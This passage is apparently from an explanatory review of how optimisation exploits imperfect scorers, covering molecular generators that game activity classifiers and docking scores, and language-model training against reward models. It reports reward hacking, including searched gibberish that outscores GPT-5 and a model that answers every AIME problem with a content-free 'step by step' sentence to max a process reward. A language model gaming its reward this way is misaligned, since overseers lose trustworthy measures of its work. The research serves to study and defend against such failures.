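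The first classifier was trained on the first half of the data, and its score, $S_{opt}$, guided the search. The second, the model control, was trained on the same half with a different random seed. The third, the data control, was trained on the other half. The search didn't use the control scores, $S_{mc}$ and $S_{dc}$, so they served as independent checks. If $S_{opt}$ rises and $S_{mc}$ doesn't, the search has found quirks specific to the first classifier, since the second was trained on the same data. If only $S_{dc}$ lags behind, the quirks come from the half of the data that the first two classifiers share.

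All three were random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. The score is the fraction of trees that vote "active". The trees' only input is a fingerprint, a list of 1,024 zeros and ones that records which small groups of neighbouring atoms the molecule contains.

Renz and colleagues ran each of three generators ten times on each protein. The first was a genetic algorithm that altered and recombined molecules and kept the highest scorers. The second was a small language model that wrote molecules as text strings and then trained on its own best outputs. The third moved a swarm of points through a numerical map of molecules to find high-scoring regions.

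For every protein and every generator, $S_{opt}$ rose above both control scores. The data control score sometimes levelled off or fell while $S_{opt}$ was still rising. $S_{opt}$ was closer to the model control score than to the data control score, so quirks of the data seemed to matter more than quirks of the individual forest. The generated molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Many of the highest-scoring molecules contained reactive groups, nitrogen–fluorine bonds, or long chains of non-carbon atoms that chemists couldn't realistically make.

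Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases in the classifier. They recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. A drawback is that the data control needs data that could have been used to train a better classifier for the search.

### One extra carbon atom

In the same paper, Renz and colleagues also tested the metrics for a simpler kind of generator, which only has to produce new molecules that resemble known ones. They wrote a deliberately useless generator, AddCarbon, which picks a molecule from the training data, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in its text string, and returns the result if it is chemically valid and not already in the data. The string for ethanol is CCO, so AddCarbon might return CCCO, which is propanol, or CCOC, which is an ether.

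They scored AddCarbon with GuacaMol, a standard set of benchmarks. One of these uses the distance defined in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (2018), which applies the formula behind FID to the features of a network trained on molecules. GuacaMol converts the distance to a score where 1 is best. AddCarbon got 0.871, behind a language model with 0.913 but ahead of the other four generators, whose scores ranged from 0 to 0.863. Returning training molecules unchanged got 0.929, but with a novelty of 0. Adding a carbon atom to them raised novelty to 1.000 and lowered the distance score by only 0.058.

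The distance can detect some biases, such as a generator making too many greasy molecules. But AddCarbon's output is almost the same as the training data, so it has no such bias, and the novelty test only checks for exact copies. Some teams in the dog competition exploited a similar weakness. Renz and colleagues suggested measuring how much probability a generator assigns to real molecules outside its training data, which it can't raise by making small edits to that data.

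### The classifiers disagreed before the search began

Renz and colleagues' conclusion about the search depends on the assumption that the three classifiers would agree about ordinary molecules with high scores. If so, any disagreement about generated molecules must come from the search. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, tested this assumption on the same three proteins.

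They set aside 10% of each dataset before dividing the rest in two, so that no classifier had trained on these molecules and no generator had altered them. There were too few for smooth estimates, so they added about ten times as many close variants, made by a standard scheme medicinal chemists use to swap the groups attached to a ring. Nobody had measured these variants' activity, but the aim was only to compare the classifiers with each other.

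The classifiers already disagreed on held-out molecules from the original data. For EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest $S_{opt}$, between 0.5 and 0.6, had a data control score below 0.2. On all three proteins, the average difference between the two scores grew with $S_{opt}$ and reached about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. Selecting the molecules with the highest $S_{opt}$ from the original data, without using a generator, would therefore have produced much of the gap that Renz and colleagues reported.

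The small size of the datasets makes this less surprising. EGFR had 842 molecules, of which 40 were active, so each half contained only about 20 active ones. DRD2 had 59 active molecules out of 842, and JAK2 had 140 out of 667. Many forests can fit so little data equally well, which is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The result is also a case of regressional Goodhart, since some molecules get top scores partly because they happen to resemble the active molecules in one half of the data.

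### What the tolerance intervals can show

To see whether this disagreement could explain the whole gap, Langevin and colleagues worked out what the control scores should look like if the search did nothing unusual. Suppose that at step $t$ the generated molecules have optimisation scores with distribution $P_t(s)$. If the classifiers disagree about them exactly as much as they do about held-out molecules, the data control scores should follow

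$$\int P(S_{dc} \mid S_{opt} = s)\, P_t(s)\, ds.$$

They estimated this by dividing the range of $S_{opt}$ into 25 bins. For each generated molecule, they drew ten control scores at random from the held-out molecules in the same bin. The tolerance interval for that step is the range that holds 95% of these draws. They did the same for the model control. On EGFR, a generated molecule with an $S_{opt}$ of 0.55 and a control score of 0.15 would be unremarkable, since held-out molecules in that $S_{opt}$ range also have control scores below 0.2.

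The control scores never fell below the intervals. Langevin and colleagues also found a benign explanation for why the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data. For EGFR and DRD2, the held-out molecules in the top 5% by $S_{opt}$ already had the same bias toward that half.

They make two claims about this result. The cautious one is that the original disagreement can't be ruled out as the explanation for the gap. The stronger one is that the gap isn't due to a failure of the search. Only the cautious claim follows, because the test is lenient. The interval describes individual molecules, while the curve they compared with it tracks the average over each run, which varies much less. If the control scores of ordinary molecules ran from 0.05 to 0.45 with a mean of 0.25, a search could lower the mean to 0.10 and still be inside the interval. The test also needs held-out molecules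 that score as high as the generated ones, and these run out as the search reaches higher scores.

### Classifiers built to agree

Langevin and colleagues then asked what happens when the classifiers agree from the start, and built two such cases. For JAK2, they increased the forest from 100 trees to 200. They also required every final branch of a tree to contain at least three training molecules instead of one, so a single odd molecule could no longer decide a tree's vote.

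For the other case, they used a cleaner dataset on a different protein, ALDH1. They matched each molecule with a similar one of the same class and split each pair between the two halves. This gave 18 active and 46 inactive pairs, with 45 molecules left over for testing. In both cases they also started the generators from the held-out molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of ChEMBL. They argue that a random sample introduces a distribution shift before the search begins.

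The large gap disappeared, and the control scores rose along with $S_{opt}$. This is good evidence that better-behaved classifiers and a sensible starting population can prevent the failure that Renz and colleagues measured. Both experiments changed the classifiers' agreement and the starting population together, so they don't show which change was responsible. The ALDH1 control is also less independent than it looks, because two classifiers trained on very similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a molecule is active.

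Even when all three scores agreed, the language model produced strings of repeated tetrazole rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no drug chemist would want. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a separate problem from the gap between scores. But it means that a control classifier can completely miss an exploitative input if the fingerprints and training data don't cover the input's flaw.

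Renz and colleagues found that an optimised score can far exceed what an equally good classifier would predict, and a chemist who trusts that score will waste money whatever causes the gap. Langevin and colleagues showed that the gap can arise without strange molecules or an especially clever search, and that comparing classifiers on held-out data beforehand can reveal the risk. Neither group measured the activity of any generated molecule, so neither study shows how often the high scores were wrong.

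### Other scorers, and assays with known answers

Later papers have also rescored designs with a different predictor, usually as a weaker test. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) optimised molecules with a random forest and rescored them with two other types of model. Its method came first under all three. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar check, because a generator could overfit the biases of one evaluator. In the first paper, all three models were trained on the same data, so its check, like the model control, can't detect errors that come from the data. Those errors seemed to be the larger problem in 2019.

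A different kind of scorer gives a more independent check. Many generators optimise a docking score, which uses the shapes and charges of a molecule and a protein to estimate how well the molecule fits into a pocket in the protein. Docking needs no training data on the protein, but Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, note that scores from Vina, a popular docking program, correlate strongly with molecular size and that adding atoms can inflate them.

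Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, optimised docking alone and got heavy, greasy molecules that they call not meaningful. When they also rewarded a plausible synthesis route, the molecules that docked well had an average weight of 442 and a drug-likeness score of 0.36 out of 1. Adding rewards for drug-likeness and simplicity changed these to 368 and 0.70, but the number of clearly different molecules that docked well fell from 49 to 4 for the same amount of computation. The extra rewards are proxies too, so adding them blocks known exploits but does not provide an independent check.

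*Hit Expansion via Localized Exploration of Synthesizable Chemical Space* (2026) optimised molecules for Vina scores, then rescored the top 50 with GNINA, a learned scorer that the search had not used. Its method, HELiX, beat a well-known rival on both scorers, and the paper concludes that its gains are not just exploitation of Vina. The evidence is thin because the two scorers had a rank correlation below 0.3. Good results on both are encouraging, but with so little agreement it's hard to say which scorer, if either, tracks real binding. Materials scientists have a stronger option. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), where a generator had exploited its reward by producing crystals made of a single element, the final check was a quantum-mechanical calculation that no reward had used.

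In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) addressed the problem of not knowing molecules' real activity by simulating it with a neural network that returns a value for any molecule. To imitate a drug project, they "measured" a small sample of molecules with the simulator, trained an ordinary predictor on the results, and had a generator optimise the predicted activity. They then looked up the simulator's values for the molecules the generator selected.

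Many of the selected molecules were false positives, even when the predictor did very well on ordinary test data. The earlier dispute lacked this kind of evidence, which checks the predictor against the truth instead of against another classifier. Gendreau and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when a drug must meet several targets at once, because the training data then usually contains no molecule that meets them all, so the predictors have to extrapolate. However, the truth in these experiments is itself a neural network, and real proteins may be easier or harder to predict.

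### Keeping the search where the predictors are trusted

Chemists worried about extrapolation long before they had molecule generators. They usually address it by defining an applicability domain, the set of molecules on which they trust a model, much as an OOD detector does for images. In November 2004 the OECD adopted principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, and one of them is that a model should have a defined domain, according to *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*. But *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) found that about 37% of the thyroid disruption models it covered defined no domain, and that there is no single accepted way to define one.

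A common way to define a model's applicability domain is by similarity to the training data. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fingerprint features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Two molecules with 40 features each, 30 of them shared, have a similarity of 30/50, or 0.6. A molecule is inside the domain if its similarity to at least one training molecule reaches a threshold $\rho$. Raising $\rho$ makes predictions inside the domain more trustworthy but also makes the domain smaller.

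A drug needs several properties at once, and each predictor has its own training data and so its own domain. With strict thresholds, the domains may not overlap at all. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, proposed a method called DyRAMO that searches for the best thresholds along with the molecules. For a molecule with similarity $s_i$ to the training data of predictor $i$, the reward is

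$$R = \begin{cases} \left(\prod_i v_i^{w_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } s_i \geq \rho_i \text{ for every } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ measures how desirable the predicted property is and $w_i$ is its weight. A molecule outside any one of the domains gets nothing, however good its predictions. Inside all of them, the geometric mean penalises a molecule that is excellent in one respect and terrible in another.

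DyRAMO picks a set of thresholds, runs the generator, and scores the result by multiplying the average reward of the top 10% of molecules by a measure of how strict the thresholds were. It uses these scores to choose which thresholds to try next. Three properties gave 512,000 possible combinations of thresholds, and each search tried 40.

Yoshizawa and colleagues used DyRAMO to design EGFR inhibitors that would also survive in the body and pass through membranes. Without any domains, the predicted properties improved, but the molecules drifted away from the training data and looked nothing like known EGFR drugs. DyRAMO set the thresholds at 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The best designs had predicted activities high enough for potent drugs and contained quinazoline, a double ring found in many known EGFR inhibitors.

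In another run, Yoshizawa and colleagues removed the approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data, and DyRAMO rediscovered one of them, gefitinib. This shows that the overlap contains real drugs, but it is weaker evidence that the method can find new ones. Under the similarity rule, gefitinib could earn a reward only if similar molecules remained in the predictors' training data. The generator may also have seen gefitinib itself, because it was trained on 224,153 ChEMBL entries and the drugs were removed only from the predictors' data.

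The main drawback is reduced novelty. A threshold of 0.66 means every successful design shares about two-thirds of its combined features with some molecule chemists have already tested against EGFR. Yoshizawa and colleagues report that some designs extended into regions without training molecules, but a completely new kind of inhibitor would get a reward of zero. The drawbacks also grow with the number of requirements. When they tried 13 properties, most of the thresholds were low, so the domains offered less protection where it was most needed.

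A predictor can also be badly wrong about a molecule very similar to its training data, because a tiny change sometimes destroys a molecule's activity. Chemists call this an activity cliff. Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest treating predicted cliffs as outside the domain, but concede that current methods can't find them all. They didn't make or test any of their designs.

### Designs tested in the laboratory

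Such tests are still rare. Liu and Liu found that most papers on generators stop at computational evaluation. Exceptions include rentosertib, a lung-disease drug that came from an AI-based programme and has reached a mid-stage clinical trial. Van den Broek, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, write that generative AI has yet to show clear and consistent value in drug discovery projects.

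The most direct laboratory test of exploitation concerns proteins. Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, wanted to improve an antibody's grip on its target. They trained a Gaussian process, a model that returns a prediction $\mu(x)$ for each sequence $x$ along with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that grows away from the training data. One search maximised $\mu(x)$ alone. The other maximised

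$$\rho\,\mu(x) - \sigma(x),$$

where $\rho$ is now a tolerance for risk, which they set to 0.15. Suppose one sequence has a prediction of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has 14 and 3. The plain search prefers the second. The cautious search gives the first a score of 0.5 and the second −0.9, so it prefers the first.

Takizawa and colleagues tested the top 48 antibodies from each search in the laboratory. The plain search's antibodies had higher predicted binding, but cells produced too little of them to measure whether they bound. Cells produced almost all of the cautious search's antibodies, and five of the 48 bound more strongly than anything in the training data. The predictor was trained only to predict binding, so it had no information about whether cells could make a given antibody, and the plain search had moved to sequences that cells could barely produce.

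The comparison is clean because the two searches differed only in the penalty, but it covers only one antibody and one search method. The laboratory measured each design once, and repeated measurements of a reference antibody varied by about 16%, so luck may have helped some of the five winners. In a separate computer test on fluorescent proteins, the penalized search stayed closer to known sequences, but its top designs weren't significantly brighter according to a model trained on far more data. The penalty seems to help most by preventing complete failures.

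Antibiotics provide more examples, but most of them use a predictor to filter molecules after generation, which applies less search pressure than steering the generator. Köllen, Schuh and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics*, generated 3,553 molecules and ranked them by predicted ease of synthesis and predicted accumulation in Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra membrane that keeps most drugs out. Getting into a bacterium is only one of the things an antibiotic has to do. After chemists removed the unpromising molecules, the team made 11. One worked against *Staphylococcus aureus*, but none worked against the Gram-negative species that the ranking was meant to target.

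The team then made 40 variants of the one success, again choosing those with the best predicted accumulation, and 17 were active against the Gram-negative *E. coli*. The best was far more potent than two related marketed drugs, but it harmed human cells at only about six times the concentration needed to stop *E. coli*. There was no comparison group of variants that the model had ranked low, so it's unclear how much the predictions contributed.

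Other projects report higher hit rates. *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (2026) describes a project by Krishnan and colleagues that generated over 36 million candidates and tested 24, of which seven showed selective antibacterial activity. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* (2026) reports a project that generated 104 antimicrobial peptides, predicted that 26 would be potent, and tested three, all of which worked. These results show that generated molecules can be real antibiotics, but they are weak evidence of how reliable the top scores were, because people chose a few candidates from a much longer list and didn't test the rest.

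## Reward models that prefer gibberish to good answers

Developers ask people whether a language model's answers are helpful because no instrument can measure this, whereas chemists can eventually make a molecule and measure whether it works. People can't grade every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, while some other automatic graders write out a verdict in words.

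### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. Most reward models turn these labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

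Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is softmax with two classes and the two scores as logits, so a lead of 3 gives the same 95% as the cat photograph's logits of 4 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that people gave.

As with softmax, only the differences between scores matter. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 17 is therefore good or bad only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The formula also sets no upper limit on scores. The loss covers only the pairs in the training data, which are mostly readable text, so it barely constrains the scores of anything else, just as the cat-and-dog classifier's training barely constrained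 its outputs for aeroplanes.

Developers then use the reward model for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each repetition tends to move the model further from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

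$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and the average runs over the trained model's own answers. Its unit is the nat. If every answer the trained model gives is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

Best-of-$n$ sampling raises the score without any training. The starting model writes $n$ answers, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the starting model is at most

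$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 3.62 nats for $n = 100$. Many papers treat the formula as exact, but Wahi and Eisenstein and colleagues both give it as an upper bound. For example, if the model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of 100 changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how the quality of answers changes as optimization raises a reward model's score. Enough human grading would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then raised the proxy's score, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$, and tracked how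 the gold score changed.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues defined the distance as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. At a distance of 5, the gain is back to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, although its formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

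Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

Larger reward models did better, with $\beta$ shrinking smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, so larger models helped only by slowing the decline, which also moves the peak higher and further out. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped a lot, while training four times on the same ones made no difference.

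The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the reward model than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so KL distance is unsuitable for comparing the two methods.

Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart and $\beta$ to extremal Goodhart, two types of Goodhart's law. With normally distributed noise, regressional Goodhart would only slow the rise in the gold score, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would learn to favour length, and training against it would then produce answers far longer than any in the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large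 Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives much the same explanation.

In one of the paper's examples, the gold model itself scored a wrong answer above the correct one, which is a weakness of the set-up. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The curves therefore measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any difference between the labels and what people want would be additional.

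*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well when GPT-4 judged quality, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out what Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how much the amount of data matters. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

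$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with the number of draws. Allowing a divergence much above $\log(pM)$ therefore adds risk without adding to the possible gain.

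They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. A straight line explained 57.1%. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish. If peak quality is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

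Wahi cites an analysis in which quality can rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the scorer makes errors.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

The answers in those experiments were readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a search could also find obvious nonsense that scored highly. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

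A language model was trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the target reward model. Before the reward model read an answer, a fixed substitution replaced the answer's tokens (words and word fragments) with other tokens. The language model's ordinary sentences therefore reached the reward model as nonsense, and training searched for the nonsense that scored best. This search used only the scores, not the reward model's parameters.

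Zhang and colleagues tested two substitutions on 100 prompts, with eight answers to each, and compared the scores with those of answers by GPT-5.

| Answers | Average score | Share that beat GPT-5 on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Searched nonsense, one substitution | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Searched nonsense, another substitution | +43.78 | 100% |

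One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A string of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how large these gaps are. The lower of the two nonsense averages is 16.16 points above GPT-5's, which corresponds to a preference probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-16.16}} \approx 0.9999999.$$

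Taken literally, these scores mean that people would prefer the nonsense about 10 million times as often as GPT-5's answer. This conversion is rough because it uses averages over many prompts, and the formula probably isn't well calibrated at such extremes. But reinforcement learning uses the raw scores, whether or not the implied probabilities make sense.

The random tokens are as far from normal text as the searched nonsense, yet they scored about 21 points below GPT-5 and never beat it. The substitution alone didn't produce high scores either. Before training, the scrambled answers averaged −18.15, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The reward model therefore gives low scores to most nonsense, and a test on random tokens would have suggested that it was safe. The patterns that score high are rare and took a search to find. Similarly, Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had fairly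 low confidence on blurred noise until a search adjusted the pixels.

The patterns' high scores also depended on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut one attack's answers short, every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The answers' average score rose from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to over +30 at the full 2,048, so checking only the first part of each answer would have missed the problem.

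A related reward model, built on Qwen3 instead of Llama, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12 and random tokens averaged −7.94, while the two kinds of nonsense found by search averaged +16.86 and +14.81.

The study shows that the reward model has these errors and that a search can find them using scores alone, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained in the usual way would end up writing gibberish. In ordinary training, the reward model scores what the language model wrote, with no substitution in between, and a model that starts out writing fluent English would rarely produce such strings. Zhang and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero, so the search wasn't penalized for drifting away from normal text.

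### Rewarding each step of a solution

For mathematics, developers often use process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the result. This should make exploitation harder, because every step has to look right. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary reinforcement learning and no altered tokens. They trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Its only reward was the score from a process reward model, and they separately checked how many final answers were correct.

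With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 out of 1, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached the maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The Qwen reward model checks each step of a solution for mistakes, and the solution's score is that of its worst step. The language model ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply contains no mathematics, so it had no mathematical mistakes to lower its score.

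A language model trained on scores from the Skywork model, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain in score came from style by having GPT-4o reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 competition, the average score was 0.246 for the untrained model and 0.641 for the trained one. Rewording lowered the trained model's score to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for it to have come from solving many more problems.

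An ordinary test would probably not have revealed this reliance on style. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the score of a larger Skywork model usually changed by less than 0.1. Training had found phrasings that affected scores far more than the differences between ordinary solutions did.

They also attacked the reward models directly, using gradients to find 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, adding these tokens raised Skywork-1.5B's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was much harder to fool, and the Qwen model's score fell. Yet Qwen had given full marks to a reply with no content, so resistance to one kind of search is weak evidence of resistance to another.

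The scores approached the maximum even though almost every answer was wrong. This is stronger evidence than the flat accuracy, because such a small model might not have learned to solve AIME problems even with a perfect reward.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

The standard protection is to subtract a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

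where $\lambda$ sets the cost of each nat. The penalty works best against outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. A model that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence equal to the negative logarithm of that answer's original probability. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a 2,048-token string of nonsense a probability of 1 in 1,000. Always writing that string costs about 14,000 nats, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.01 the penalty is about 140 points. That is far more than the 16 points by which one kind of searched nonsense beat GPT-5.

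The penalty is much less effective against exploits that look like normal text. If the starting model replies with just the "step by step" sentence once in 10,000 times, a model that always does so is only 9.2 nats away from it. At the same $\lambda$ the penalty is 0.09 points, far less than the perfect score of 1 that the reply earns. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct any of the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to move away from its starting point when the new answers really are better.

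Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how strongly the result depends on $\lambda$. The model that maximises the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer becomes $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely relative to the others. This factor is about 7 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from using a proxy can grow exponentially as the errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

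Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. For a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Stopping early is still useful, but the proxy score doesn't show when the gold score has peaked and training should stop.

Best-of-$n$ limits the distance automatically. It can return only text that the starting model wrote, and choosing the best of 100 answers keeps the divergence to 3.62 nats or less. If the starting model produces an exploit once in a million answers, 100 samples will include it only 0.01% of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ came close to the highest reward theoretically possible at each distance, on one safety task and one summarisation task, while three common training algorithms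 fell well short. However, the model has to write $n$ answers every time someone uses it. Wahi also stresses that a small distance doesn't rule out exploits, because they may already be common in the starting model's answers.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of the mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five models. In some groups, the models differed only in the random seed for the final training on human preferences. In others, they also differed in the seed for pretraining, the much longer stage in which a language model learns from general text.

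In one study, the 25 largest reward models trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. This disagreement is another case of underspecification, and it is why averaging the models' scores can help.

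A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with those from the starting model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Those chosen by averaging five models won 87.3% of the time when the five had the same pretraining, and 90% when their pretraining differed. In reinforcement learning, the groups with different pretraining also had the fewest cases of quality falling as training continued.

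These figures may be too generous, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, detected more reward hacking. It also rated the results of the ensembles higher than those of single models.

Ensembles can't remove errors that all their members share. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the ensemble rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes.

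Suppose five reward models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each also adds 10 points for a list. Averaging their scores cuts the random error to about 4.5 points but leaves the bonus for lists at 10. More generally, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors average out to zero, training on a large enough ensemble gives the same result as training on the true reward, but reward hacking persists if the members share errors.

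Some ensembles lower an answer's score by the standard deviation of the members' scores, to penalise answers that the members score differently. This doesn't help with shared errors, because the members then give similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move answers so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Training reward models on their own failures

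Developers can correct errors that a whole ensemble shares by collecting human judgments of the answers the model has started writing, training a new reward model on them and continuing the run. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a run of distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold score. They assumed, without testing it, that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the rounds' distances sum to $d$.

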